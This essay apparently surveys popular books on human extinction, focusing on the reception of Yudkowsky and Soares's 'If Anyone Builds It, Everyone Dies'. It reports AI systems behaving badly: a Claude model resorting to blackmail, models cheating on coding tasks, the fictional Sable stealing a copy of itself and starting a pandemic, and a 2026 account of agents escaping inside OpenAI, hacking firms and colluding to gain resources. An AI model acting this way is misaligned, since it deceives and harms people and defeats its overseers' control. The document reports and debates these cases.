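# Popular books about human extinction and collapse: how they have been received and what they change

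## What doom books are and how their effect can be measured

A doom book is a popular non-fiction book whose main claim is that civilisation or humanity may soon collapse or die out. The term as used here does not imply that the author is right or wrong. Examples range from *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich forecast mass famine, to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that advanced AI would kill everyone. Others have written about nuclear war, climate change and engineered disease. Nearly all these authors hoped that readers would worry and that governments would then act. People disagree about whether this works and whether anyone should try it.

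An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. The boundary between doom books and other books is a bit unclear. For example, the reading list in the Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* includes Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which is not a doom book in the sense used here because it covers utopian futures as well as extinction.

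### Possible, likely, or certain unless we change course

The claim in a doom book may be that catastrophe is possible, likely, or certain unless we change course. These claims need very different support. To show that catastrophe is possible, an author needs a mechanism and no known fact that blocks it. To show that it is likely, the author needs something like a track record, or at least a defensible forecast. To show that it is certain unless we change course, the author has to rule out every other escape, including luck and remedies nobody has thought of yet.

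Schell (1982) wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* that it would be a misrepresentation either to call human extinction certain or to rule it out. A nuclear war might not come. If it did, the two sides might not use all their weapons, the damage to the ozone layer might be moderate, and the ecosphere might withstand even severe damage. No experiment could settle the question, because there is only one earth. He reasoned that extinction would end all human purposes for good, so the stake is infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that possibility and certainty differ scientifically, but "morally they are the same".

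That last step is hard to accept as it stands. Any non-zero chance of extinction, an asteroid strike included, would carry the same infinite weight, so the argument gives no way to choose between dangers, or to care that one of them had halved. It also makes the book easy to misremember. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, summarised Schell as saying there was "a good chance" that full-scale nuclear war could lead to extinction, which is already stronger than what Schell wrote. (Martin's own complaint was that Schell would introduce a worst case as a possibility and later drop the qualifications.)

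In his 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation "no better than 50-50" odds of surviving the century, as quoted in Tickell's review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. When an interviewer in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* called such odds of survival "horrendous", Rees had to explain that he meant the survival of civilisation. He put the probability of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war at 50 per cent, and thought it unlikely that everyone would die. The book's titles, *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States, probably added to the confusion.

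The best-known number in the genre comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that his definition covers unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction, but the headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) mentions only extinction. The figure also assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the risks. Ord thinks the danger is about twice as high if humanity carries on as usual.

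Such numbers come mostly from judgement. Asteroid estimates can at least draw on a record of past impacts. One researcher used the history of impacts on the moon to put the chance of an extinction-level strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, while Ord says 1 in a million. No comparable record exists for AI, where Ord says 1 in 10. Ord warns that his figures show only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that margin surprisingly narrow, which seems fair. His ranking of the dangers is probably more reliable than the values.

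*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report on a computer model of the world economy, comes close to claiming that disaster is certain unless we change course. In the model's standard run, covering 1900 to 2100, non-renewable resources run out by the middle of the 21st century and industry, food and population fall steeply. When the modellers doubled the resources, runaway pollution ended growth instead, a few decades later. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) reports that the modellers often said their graphs showed only general tendencies and predicted nothing. But they also wrote that growth would reach its limits "sometime in the next one hundred years" if trends continued unchanged, which most readers would take as a forecast.

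The Ehrlichs went further. Early editions of *The Population Bomb* open by stating that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", which presents at least the first wave of famine as unavoidable. Doomism is the belief that nobody can prevent catastrophe any longer, and the word is also used to accuse people of spreading that belief. The label fits the Ehrlichs' opening page better than their later chapters, which set out what governments and readers should do.

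The table gives each author's claim as first published, but authors sometimes revise their claims. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord went back over four of the biggest risks after, by his count, about five years of change.

| Year | Book | Threat | Claimed likelihood or date | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich (Anne Ehrlich uncredited) | Famine from overpopulation | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone does | Halt population growth, by compulsion if necessary; grow more food |
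| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth*, Donella Meadows and colleagues | Resource exhaustion, pollution | Limits reached within 100 years if trends continue | Level off population and industry on purpose |
| 1982 | *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell | Nuclear war | Extinction possible; no probability | Disarm, and in the end give up national sovereignty |
| 2003 | *Our Final Hour*, Martin Rees | Misuse of, or accidents with, new technology | No better than even odds that present civilisation lasts the century | Public awareness; steer technology towards benign uses |
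| 2014 | *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom | Superintelligence with aims unlike ours | Catastrophe a plausible default outcome; no probability | Learn to control such a system before anyone builds it |
| 2019 | *The Uninhabitable Earth*, David Wallace-Wells | Climate change | Whole regions unliveable by about 2100 if emissions keep climbing | Carbon tax, an end to fossil fuels, new farming and diets, carbon capture |
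| 2020 | *The Precipice*, Toby Ord | All existential risks | 1 in 6 over the next century; 1 in 10 from AI | Research, policy and international cooperation on each risk |
| 2024 | *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, Annie Jacobsen | Nuclear war | Possible at any time; 72 minutes from first launch to the end | None offered |
| 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Superintelligence | Extinction all but certain if anyone builds it with present methods; no date | A worldwide halt, enforced by treaty |

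### From the book to a result

Between a printed book and a safer world there are several links, and a book can succeed at one and fail at the next.

The chain of effects starts with who reads the book or hears of it. Usually, many more people hear of a book than read it. Paul Ehrlich reached television viewers through Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*, and the Australian politician Andrew Leigh cited Ord's 1 in 6 estimate in a speech in Melbourne. The next stage is whether those people now believe the danger is real, near or probable. Salience, which is how high an issue ranks in people's attention compared with other issues, is a separate stage, because someone may agree that nuclear war could end civilisation and still go a year without thinking about it. The last two stages are what people do, such as voting, giving money, protesting or changing jobs, and then what governments do.

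*The Limits to Growth* sold 10 million copies, but forty years later American Scientist judged that its model had still not earned the confidence that would make it useful as a basis for changing policy. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) wrote that there had been "no controversy" over the original book's significance in calling attention to population. That may well be true, but it leaves open what the attention led to. Gains can also be temporary. The New Republic, looking back at Schell, describes an anti-nuclear awakening in the early 1980s that faded with the end of the Cold War, while thousands of warheads stayed in place.

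The steps don't always happen in order. A minister can change a policy after reading a book, even if public opinion hasn't changed.

The way an author presents the danger may matter as much as the danger itself. A doom book is usually a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to its audience. Researchers who study fear appeals pay close attention to efficacy, the belief that a response to the threat would work and that one can carry it out. Doom books differ a lot in how much they encourage this belief. Collina (2024), in *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes*, praised Jacobsen's storytelling but noted that she offers no solutions, because she did not want to leave her "lane as a journalist and as a storyteller". He proposed some himself, including that the United States retire its land-based missiles. Authors also choose a framing, meaning which side of the same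 facts to stress. For example, a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe can also be described as a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding it. Any message can also backfire, meaning that it has the opposite of its intended effect.

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* suggests that 1 in 6 is about the right figure for psychological impact, because 1 in 100 might feel small enough to ignore and 1 in 3 might cause panic or sound like raving. This guess is plausible, but checking it would take an experiment.

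### What each kind of evidence can show

Sales figures measure only the first step, buying the book, and people never finish many of the books they buy. Reviewers have presumably read the book, but they bring their own opinions to it. Collina, who welcomed Jacobsen's book, is a former policy adviser at Ploughshares Fund and had already co-written a book on the dangers of presidential launch authority. Tickell, who doubted Rees's odds, conceded that he himself might be "a bright-eyed optimist". Their reviews are good evidence of how the arguments looked to informed people, but they do little to show that either book changed anyone's mind.

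Ordinary readers select themselves in the same way, and the distortion can be large. Suppose that 20 per cent of the public already fears some catastrophe, and that 1 in 100 of the fearful buy a book about it, against 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Then about 71 per cent of the buyers were afraid before they opened it. A pollster who compared readers with the general public would find a gap in worry of about 51 percentage points even if the book had no effect.

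A before-and-after survey is somewhat better. Researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after they read a book, without a comparison group. Each person's earlier answers serve as a baseline, which accounts for how worried they already were. But other events between the two surveys can also change their answers, and doom books tend to sell when the news is already frightening. People may also pick up a book because their views are starting to shift, in which case some of the change would have happened anyway. Those who dislike the book may not answer the second survey. Even without these problems, the result would apply only to the kind of people who choose to read such books.

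Randomised experiments avoid the problem of self-selection by assigning people by chance to a frightening text, a different text or none, so any difference between the groups beyond the play of chance comes from what they read. A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many messages on the same outcomes, which lets researchers compare a gloomy message with a hopeful one, for example. Few people will read a 300-page book for a study, so experimenters mostly use short texts or video clips and measure beliefs or intentions soon afterwards, often in people who would never have chosen to read the book. Much of the best evidence on doom books therefore comes from studies of articles, films and single paragraphs, and applying it to a whole book takes some guesswork. These experiments also don't measure effects on governments.

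For policy, that leaves historical case studies. A historian can check whether officials cited a book, whether decisions followed its publication, and whether the same decisions came in places where few people read it, but can't rerun the decade without the book. Schell, for example, wrote *The Fate of the Earth* while senior members of the Reagan administration were talking about winnable nuclear wars, and The New York Review of Books pointed out that other writers had been describing the same prospect for well over two decades. Either Schell's prose or the political moment may have made the difference. The same difficulty applies to the Center for AI Safety's claim that *Superintelligence* "launched modern AI safety concerns". The claim is quite possibly right, but to support it someone would have to trace who read Bostrom and what they did next.

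Self-defeating prophecies, predictions that fail because people acted on them, also make the historical record hard to interpret. The Ehrlichs have suggested that warnings like theirs helped to bring about preventive action. If so, the absence of the famines they predicted would count partly in their favour. But the famines would also be absent if the forecast was simply wrong. To show that a warning averted a disaster, one has to identify the action taken, show that the warning prompted it, and show that it was big enough to prevent the disaster.

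### Four views of doom books

Defenders of doom books say that authors should frighten people because the danger is real and because fear has moved voters and governments before. Others accept the danger but think that fear paralyses readers, who look away or give up when they see no way out. Sceptics of the forecasts reply that the alarms are false, and that each failed prophecy makes the next warning harder to believe, even if it is true. Other critics, concerned mostly with AI, object that talk of extinction hides harms that people suffer now and helps AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful. Some of these views are compatible. Someone might think Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence and still think that terror is a bad way to get a treaty. Experiments on readers can help show whether fear moves people to act or paralyses them, but not whether a forecast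 is true.

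## How If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies was received

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale in the United States on 16 September 2025, and within weeks some reviewers had recommended it to everyone while others had dismissed it. Reviewers were often arguing about separate issues, and could be right about one and wrong about the others. Some criticized the reasoning, and others the shortage of evidence. Many disliked the prose or the title, and a few opposed the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

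### The argument and the remedy

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, sets out the authors' case at length. In outline it runs like this:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence unless governments stop them. Company heads say they are trying, AI systems that do AI research could speed up the work, and no law of physics keeps machines below human ability.
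2. Its makers won't understand it. Engineers don't write a modern AI system line by line. They set up billions of numbers and let an algorithm adjust them for months while it processes trillions of words. Nobody can then look at the numbers and work out what the system will do. The authors' phrase for this is "grown, not crafted".
3. It will pursue goals. The chess engine Stockfish protects its queen because that helps it to win, and in this thin sense it "wants" to win. The authors expect any training that rewards success to produce wanting of this kind.
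4. The goals won't be the intended ones. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and the result was a species that likes ice cream. An AI system that behaves helpfully in training may likewise turn out to want something strange once it has more options.
5. It would win, and everyone would die as a side effect. It could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody has thought of. It wouldn't need to hate anyone. Keeping people alive just isn't the most efficient way to get whatever it wants.

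Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers can test their safety methods only before an AI system is able to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work on the first attempt once it is able to. Much of the book's argument depends on this claim. They compare the problem to space probes, whose defects often show up only after launch, and to nuclear reactors, where a runaway reaction can outpace the operators. They also compare it to computer security, except that the intelligent attacker could be the AI system itself. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and ends up covering the Earth with power plants.

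The book proposes an international treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. According to Collier's Asterisk magazine review, *More Was Possible*, the book would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

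### From research to alarm

Collier recounts that Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He soon came to think that such a system would be dangerous. Until about 2022, according to a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), the institute mainly did technical research on how to build one without catastrophe. The research did not find a way. In the comments under the appeal, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, described an ambitious research push of 2020 and 2021 as the right bet but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

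On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a doomist post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because survival was "unattainable". The book is just as gloomy about the technical problem, but it argues that governments can still prevent superintelligence because nobody has built one yet. MIRI now describes its work as raising an alarm, and at the end of 2025 about seven of its full-time staff, including the book's two authors, worked on communications.

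The title follows fairly directly from this. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they were not exaggerating for effect, and that they hoped to rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people" to take the danger seriously. *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a collection of responses compiled by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes two further explanations. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, said Yudkowsky and Soares would do the world a disservice if they understated how confident they are. Another commenter thought the title came from years of people misreading Yudkowsky, apparently on purpose, which led him to leave as little room for misreading as he can.

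Yudkowsky and Soares were less blunt about what they want in the long run. A largely sympathetic review in the magazine Arc pointed out that both men think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, perhaps one built by a more intelligent, re-engineered humanity. The reviewer, who rejects that vision, said they play it down to build a coalition. That is reasonable in a campaign for a halt, since people who disagree about the far future can still agree on stopping now, but some of their allies might want to be told about the long-term goal.

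### Sales, lists and endorsements

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI also reports that it made Audible's best-of-the-year list and The New Yorker's list of the year's best books so far, and the publisher's description on Apple Books adds lists from The Guardian and Booklist. David Shariatmadari reviewed the book favourably in The Guardian. MIRI has published ranks but no sales total, though it did say that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income from it. The authors had expected this, writing before publication that they would probably never "see a dime".

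A bestseller rank reflects how many copies sell in a single week, and MIRI worked hard to raise first-week sales. It offered two online events with the authors to anyone who pre-ordered. In its release-day announcement, it told supporters that pre-orders and first-week sales count together, and suggested buying a few extra copies as Christmas gifts. Publishers and authors routinely do this, but it means the rank partly measures how many committed supporters MIRI already had. The average of 4.7 stars at Apple Books comes from only 78 ratings. A survey at a Harvard book talk tried to measure whether people changed their minds.

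The interviews probably reached far more people than the book did. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared with Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and the science broadcaster Hank Green, among others, and MIRI counts the views in the millions. Its staff found strangers more aware of the issue than before, and several members of Congress had told them that the book affected their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to assess the impact with confidence. When a commenter under the fundraising appeal asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how anyone could tell, the employee answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk" but did not really explain how success could be judged.

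An unusually wide range of people endorsed the book. Yudkowsky and Soares's own site for it quotes former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, geneticist George Church, actor Mark Ruffalo and several former national security officials. Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon also praised it.

The book's endorsers varied widely in how far they accepted its thesis. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, came closest to the title when he called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was more guarded and called it "a thought-provoking scenario" that helps to bring out critical risks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he was sceptical that AI development would lead to extinction, though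 he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. He still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. The blurbs are good evidence that respected people outside AI think the subject deserves attention, but much weaker evidence that they accept the thesis.

### Objections to the argument

The most damaging criticism of the reasoning came from people who already worry about AI. Collier, who says in her review that she is one of them, complains mainly that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve themselves so rapidly that one goes from below human ability to far above it before anyone can react. By her count the idea gets two sentences in the introduction, though she thinks the claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on it. If AI improves gradually, engineers can study each generation, catch it misbehaving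 and fix the next one. Most AI safety researchers expect something like this.

Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. He seems at least partly right. However slowly AI improves, some system has to be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried, and nobody can safely test whether it would. But the speed affects how much that system resembles earlier ones. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, a safety method that worked on the previous ten will probably work on the eleventh, whereas after a jump, those earlier successes are little evidence that it will work again. So gradual progress doesn't remove the danger, but it makes it much harder to argue that death is nearly certain.

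Kraus makes the same point. He could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study and the first one strong enough to be a point of no return. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by three founders of the AI company Mechanize, adds the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but nowhere near powerful enough to take over the world. The paper argues that AI systems will spend time in that middle range too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general idea in their online supplement with an analogy. If you tried to enslave baby dragons, it wouldn't matter whether they grew up quickly or slowly, because the adults would roast you anyway. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about how dragons respond to training. That objection is fair, and the analogy also assumes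 what it needs to show, that the dragons were hostile all along and that nobody could have found out.

Critics have objected almost as much to the comparison with evolution. Kraus notes that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Barnett and colleagues argue, more technically, that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method for training AI, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think it is more like the way a brain learns, and people often do learn what others teach them. For example, someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

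This weakens the analogy, but the lending example is reassuring mostly about familiar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a trained mind will do with options it never had in training. People who sincerely disapproved of interest have invented fees and sale-and-buyback deals that amounted to interest.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, complained that the book's argument proves far too much. He doubted the claim that nothing about a mind can be predicted from its training. He also doubted that all human influence has to come early, since people might go on rewarding and correcting AI systems for a long time. Mowshowitz replied that the book makes a much weaker claim than the first. He agreed with the book on the second, because he thinks rewards from people would stop mattering once the systems were sufficiently superhuman.

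Collier also found an inconsistency that other reviewers missed. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that AI systems will have alien values because engineers grow them. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, but he assumed then that engineers would craft the systems by hand and argued that a system's values would warp as it improved itself. The two reasons are compatible, but it is natural to suspect that the conclusion came first, since it stayed the same after the technology changed completely. Collier advised newcomers to skip the book and read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, where the argument at least makes sense on its own terms.

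Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that people could use AI systems to work out how to control later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any system clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus calls the second claim rather bold. He grants that today's chatbots are unreliable, but finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to help and still safe enough to use. It looks like people will settle the question by trying to use AI this way.

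### Objections about evidence

Barnett and colleagues have an obvious interest in the matter, since their essay opens by saying that critics accuse their work of threatening the world. But their central charge, that the book offers almost no evidence, deserves an answer. The chapter on why AI systems will have the wrong goals contains about 800 words of fictional dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but effectively no research on real systems. They call this method theology, meaning long chains of reasoning about all-powerful beings that nobody can observe, leading to a conclusion about the end of the world.

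The online supplement lists six kinds of real misbehaviour, including a version of Anthropic's Claude that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a Grok model that called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is just what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human. Collier makes a similar point about "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. She writes that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, not an alien, and that by 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and hardly ever behaved like that.

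One commenter on the essay replied that it doesn't matter whether the drives are alien, because a single human who became superintelligent would also want things that others don't, and so would be very dangerous. This reply preserves the conclusion but gives up the claim that the six cases were supposed to support. Another commenter defended the lack of data, saying that the worst behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so arguments about it have to rest on logic.

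That reply is coherent, but it strengthens the other half of the criticism, that no observation could count against the theory. If an AI system behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as support. If it behaves well, they say that it learned to act friendly and that this shows little about what it wants. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office.

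*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes a more defensible position than the cookie example suggests. Companies train their systems to be pleasant, so a system would give pleasant answers whether or not it had good goals. Nobody trains a system to blackmail people, so when one does, that is more informative than a pleasant answer. But it mainly shows that the training didn't fully work, and the conclusion that everyone dies depends on the rest of the book's argument.

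Barnett and colleagues also complain that there is no standard argument to answer and that Yudkowsky and Soares never lay out their premises cleanly. This is a reasonable complaint about the book. But a month before the book came out, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) had set out MIRI's case as five numbered claims: AI does not stop at human ability, superintelligence will very likely have goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, and an aggressive enough policy can prevent this.

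### Tone, definitions and the missing "probably"

Stephen Marche covered the book and two others on AI in The New York Times, under the headline "A.I. Bots or Us: Who Will End Humanity First?" (as given in Simanaitis, 2025, *A.I. Primers*). Marche wrote that the book "fails to define the terms of its discussion", including superintelligence and intelligence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. Adler was right, since Kraus quotes the book's definition of superintelligence in his review, though readers may still think the definitions are poor.

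Other hostile reviewers concentrated on Yudkowsky himself. Watkins (2025), in the New Statesman review *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, credited Soares mainly with curbing Yudkowsky's wordiness. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* judged the book "less a manual than a polemic" and found its arguments laboured. James Ball, in The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and "low-grade tech analysis".

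The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* opens by saying that when a book claims everyone may be about to die, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. That's right about the danger, which doesn't depend on how well the book is written. But MIRI wrote the book to change minds, and dull prose makes it worse at that. The complaint that should worry MIRI most came from Shakeel Hashim, who agrees with the book. In Transformer's *Book Review*, he said that it should be a wake-up call and that it was a shame it was "such a chore to read". The musician Grimes, by contrast, said that readers would "feel actual emotions".

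Not everyone who likes the book accepts the factual claim in its title. In his full-length *Book Review*, Mowshowitz agreed with the title except that he would put "probably" before "dies". The columnist Matthew Yglesias recommended the book but did not find zero odds of survival credible. Commenters pointed out to him that Yudkowsky and Soares put the odds of surviving at roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent, so the title slightly overstates their estimate.

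Mowshowitz called a 98 per cent probability of death an extreme level of confidence, but a lot less absurd than 2 per cent. Yudkowsky had told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus thought this premature because three large questions were still open: how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would win, and what would happen in the years before anyone built it. He also said it was too early for sceptics to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

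The book's title is conditional, which is easy to overlook. Yglesias doubts that superintelligence is imminent and says he is no "doomer", but he agrees that building one with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Chilson (2026) writes that Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI research will "inevitably" produce machines that will "inevitably" kill everyone. They do expect somebody to build superintelligence if nothing changes, but they also ask for a treaty, which would be pointless if they thought it inevitable. Chilson also objects that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that they offer a "daisy chain" of thought experiments instead. Barnett and colleagues make the same objection.

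### Objections to the treaty

Ball criticised the book's geopolitics most harshly. He reads the book as calling for the nuclear powers to monitor AI research everywhere and attack any country that continues it. He thought this had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war, and he doubted that China would stand by while the United States bombed North Korea over AI research. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations consider such policies impossible to implement and expect that they would ruin the world economy if implemented. Even Yglesias did not find the book very persuasive on solutions.

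How much risk a treaty is worth depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Suppose that without a treaty somebody will certainly build superintelligence, that enforcing one carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, and that the war would be as bad as extinction. Then someone who puts the chance of death from superintelligence at 98 per cent should sign, but someone who puts it at 5 per cent should not. This is why Collier thinks the details of the argument matter. Bloggers such as Mowshowitz are less certain than the book's authors but still recommend it to general readers, because they think more attention to AI risk is good in itself. Collier answers that the demand for strict chip controls follows only from a very specific set of beliefs, such as the belief that the danger will come from a single system which no other system could keep in check.

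The proposal has also provoked a book in reply, *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, credited to Sean Hastings and the AI model Grok 4.2. The case against a pause is that development would continue in secret, and that a superintelligence with the right goals could protect humanity from other dangers. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* lets visitors estimate the risks of each course. By default it assumes that a pause would leave 12 secret laboratories, each with a 38 per cent chance of causing doom, and that humanity survives only if none of them does. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.62¹², or about 99.7 per cent. For open development, it assumes that the risk per laboratory drops to 8 per cent and that one success is enough to save everybody.

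Most of that result comes from the assumptions. If the 12 laboratories all used the same methods and so succeeded or failed together, the figure would fall from 99.7 to 38 per cent. The rule that one open success saves everybody also leaves out the possibility that another laboratory fails first. The "anyone" in Yudkowsky and Soares's title refers to that possibility.

### The first year

A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien looked back on the year in a post on the forum LessWrong, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They gave away 1,000 e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January.

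Most of their recap concerns AI itself. In 2025 programmers began to hand hours of work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state. In May agents began to break loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet, and in July they hacked other companies. According to their recap, OpenAI only partly admitted this at the end of July, and in August the events turned out to be much worse than the first announcements implied. By their account, swarms of agents had worked together to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents had also chosen leaders, and some had sacrificed themselves for the others.

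Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that the most plausible risks were ones with precedents in existing systems, such as cheating to get a better score. The events of 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Cheating was one of the agents' aims, as Barnett and colleagues would have expected, and people discovered what the agents were doing in time to respond. But the agents also sought resources and access that nobody had given them, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares say a system will do in pursuit of almost any goal. The essay's picture of companies that release a product, notice a problem and patch it also seems less reassuring when the problem has already been on the internet for weeks.

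The summer's attacks also bear on Kraus's criticism of how the Sable story portrays the world around the AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks always blame human hackers. Kraus found this unrealistic even for 2025, and seriously implausible once AI had become so capable. So far he has been mostly right, since investigators did trace the summer's attacks to AI agents, although they took until August to work out how bad the attacks had been.

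In November 2026, Williams (2026) still called the book's title hyperbolic in *Book review*, a post on his environmental blog, The Earthbound Report. He wrote that he had spent the year reading both positive and negative books about AI, but this one had not been on his list.

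## The case for frightening readers

Most reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked whether the book is right, but even if it is, Yudkowsky and Soares could have written something calmer. People who defend doom books give four main reasons for frightening readers: honesty requires it, people can't weigh a danger they can't picture, forecasts of disaster deserve extra weight when everything is at stake, and a few alarmed readers may achieve more than millions of indifferent ones.

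### Honesty

Soares made the honesty argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, shortly before his book came out. He wrote that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so, loudly and often, especially if they work in policy. Many of them instead talk about smaller dangers that sound more respectable. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remarks were something like "AI might help Iran make nuclear material." The official answered that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

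Soares thinks that softening the message also fails as a tactic. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who helped draft it to make it much more explicit about extinction and give it real force. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares concluded that the message had already been too mild, because politicians were still treating AI as an ordinary industry that regulation might hold back. He also thought that annual reports were an oddly small request if everyone might die, and that listeners notice this. He concedes that he and the drafter each read the veto as support for what they already believed, so it didn't help settle their disagreement.

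The endorsements are better evidence. By Soares's count, he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. So a blunt message doesn't automatically put off serious people, but nobody sent the same people a gentler book for comparison.

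The philosopher Rupert Read and other British academics made a similar case about climate change in *An open letter to David Wallace-Wells*. They found his book *The Uninhabitable Earth* too optimistic, though some critics had called it alarmist. Wallace-Wells writes that we have "all the tools we need" to stop the disaster, but admits we would have to rebuild the world's infrastructure in less time than New York took to add three subway stops. They warn that people who rely on such a slim hope won't prepare for its failure. A doctor who mentions only the best case does similar harm, because the patient loses the chance to make plans.

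A sincere writer can still mislead people by sounding more certain than the evidence allows. The open letter calls some kind of societal collapse "likely", but it also describes the end of our present civilisation as certain and disaster as inevitable. Soares suggests asking doubters what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't. That is a fair reply to someone who says there is no risk, but it would be misleading as support for the claim that extinction is nearly certain, which few of those authorities believe. Honesty requires writers to state a danger as strongly as they believe in it, and also to mention that other informed people disagree. By this standard, the dinner guests were still at fault if they privately feared extinction but talked about Iran instead.

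### Imagination

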